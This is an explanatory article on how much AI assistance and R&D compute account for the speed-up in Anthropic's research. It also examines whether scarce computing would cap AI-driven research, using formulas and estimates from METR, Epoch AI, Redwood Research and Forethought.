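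Better chips also helped. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, and both improved. AI-driven research also consists largely of running agents, so the gains help laboratories as well as their customers.

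Better algorithms let a laboratory do more with the same machines. Epoch AI argues that laboratories with little computing power have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. But they need computing power to test whether those ideas work at scale. In another analysis, Epoch AI warns that much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from better training data or from a few methods that help most in very large training runs. A laboratory short of computing power would benefit less from those methods.

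*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself, tentatively about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

In the June 2026 quarter, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before, although the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI.

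Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered a genuine fourfold gain in Anthropic employees' productivity very unlikely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he interprets the claim to mean that AI help is worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

Faster researchers do not speed up research by the same amount, because experiments also need computing. Greenblatt has proposed a simple formula:

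*pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D computing^0.45*

If AI makes researchers twice as productive and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by only 46 percent. To double the pace without extra computing power, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. A July note by METR (2026) gives the same threshold.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this formula to challenge METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. If AI doubles what researchers can do, the company has a strong incentive to double its R&D computing to test the extra ideas. If it does, progress doubles, with labour responsible for 55 percent of the increase and computing for 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's estimate attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to extra computing.

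The weak point is the assumption that extra computing is always available at the same cost. During a shortage, Anthropic had to compete with other buyers for new capacity or take it from customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80 percent only if the cost of extra computing rose about 2.5 times with every doubling.

Tadepalli's argument also requires Anthropic's R&D computing to have grown faster than before. Anthropic's total spending has roughly quadrupled each year since 2023, but no public breakdown shows R&D growing faster recently. The 44 percent figure is therefore better read as what AI's share would be if R&D computing had kept up with AI's help. The true share could be well above that.

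The delays may therefore have slowed progress even as it accelerated. If Anthropic's staff were waiting for computing capacity while the pace of progress doubled, more data centres would probably have made progress faster still.

### Would scarce computing slow AI-driven research?

If AI systems become able to do nearly all the work of AI researchers, a laboratory could run millions of them, but each would still need chips to test its ideas. Those who expect computing to limit progress argue that extra researchers would soon be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

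Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses this argument using a standard formula from economics. With equal weight on computing and labour, and today's amount of each set to 1, the formula is:

*pace = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

The number ρ describes how well labour and computing can replace each other. When ρ is negative, there is a limit to how much extra labour can achieve with a fixed amount of computing. Economists disagree about its value, and the result depends heavily on it.

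| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

Even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the pace of progress if ρ is −1, or increase it 32-fold if ρ is −0.2, because computing power would limit further gains. With ten times the labour, the first three rows give similar results, so early gains from AI help are weak evidence about where the limit lies.

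Data from the laboratories have not settled whether labour can replace computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the formula. Labour appeared able to replace computing in the version that used total research computing, but not in the one that used the scale of the largest experiments, which grows as models grow.

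One reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI researchers could get more from existing chips by choosing better experiments and running the chips more efficiently. Denain and Wu assume that even large training runs use only 15 to 35 percent of a chip's rated speed. A team of AI engineers that raised this from 15 to 30 percent would double the useful computing without any new buildings.

Progress can also relax the limit over time. If a better algorithm halves the computing an experiment needs, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The formula above leaves this out because it describes research at a single moment. It also assumes that labour and computing are equally important today. If computing has grown so fast that laboratories now have too few researchers to use it well, extra AI labour will help more than the table suggests.

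In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden take such feedback into account and estimate about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast excludes both possibilities because, in their model, algorithmic progress depends only on computing.

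If computing becomes the limit, late data centres will slow software progress more than they do now. Under Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory with 58 percent of its planned R&D computing makes software progress 22 percent more slowly. With a ρ of −1, the same shortage slows progress by 27 percent at today's level of labour and by 40 percent with ten times as much labour.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Tadepalli thinks METR may be right because Anthropic can keep adding R&D computing. If so, the forecast depends on Anthropic's suppliers opening their data centres on time or Anthropic taking more computing away from its customers.
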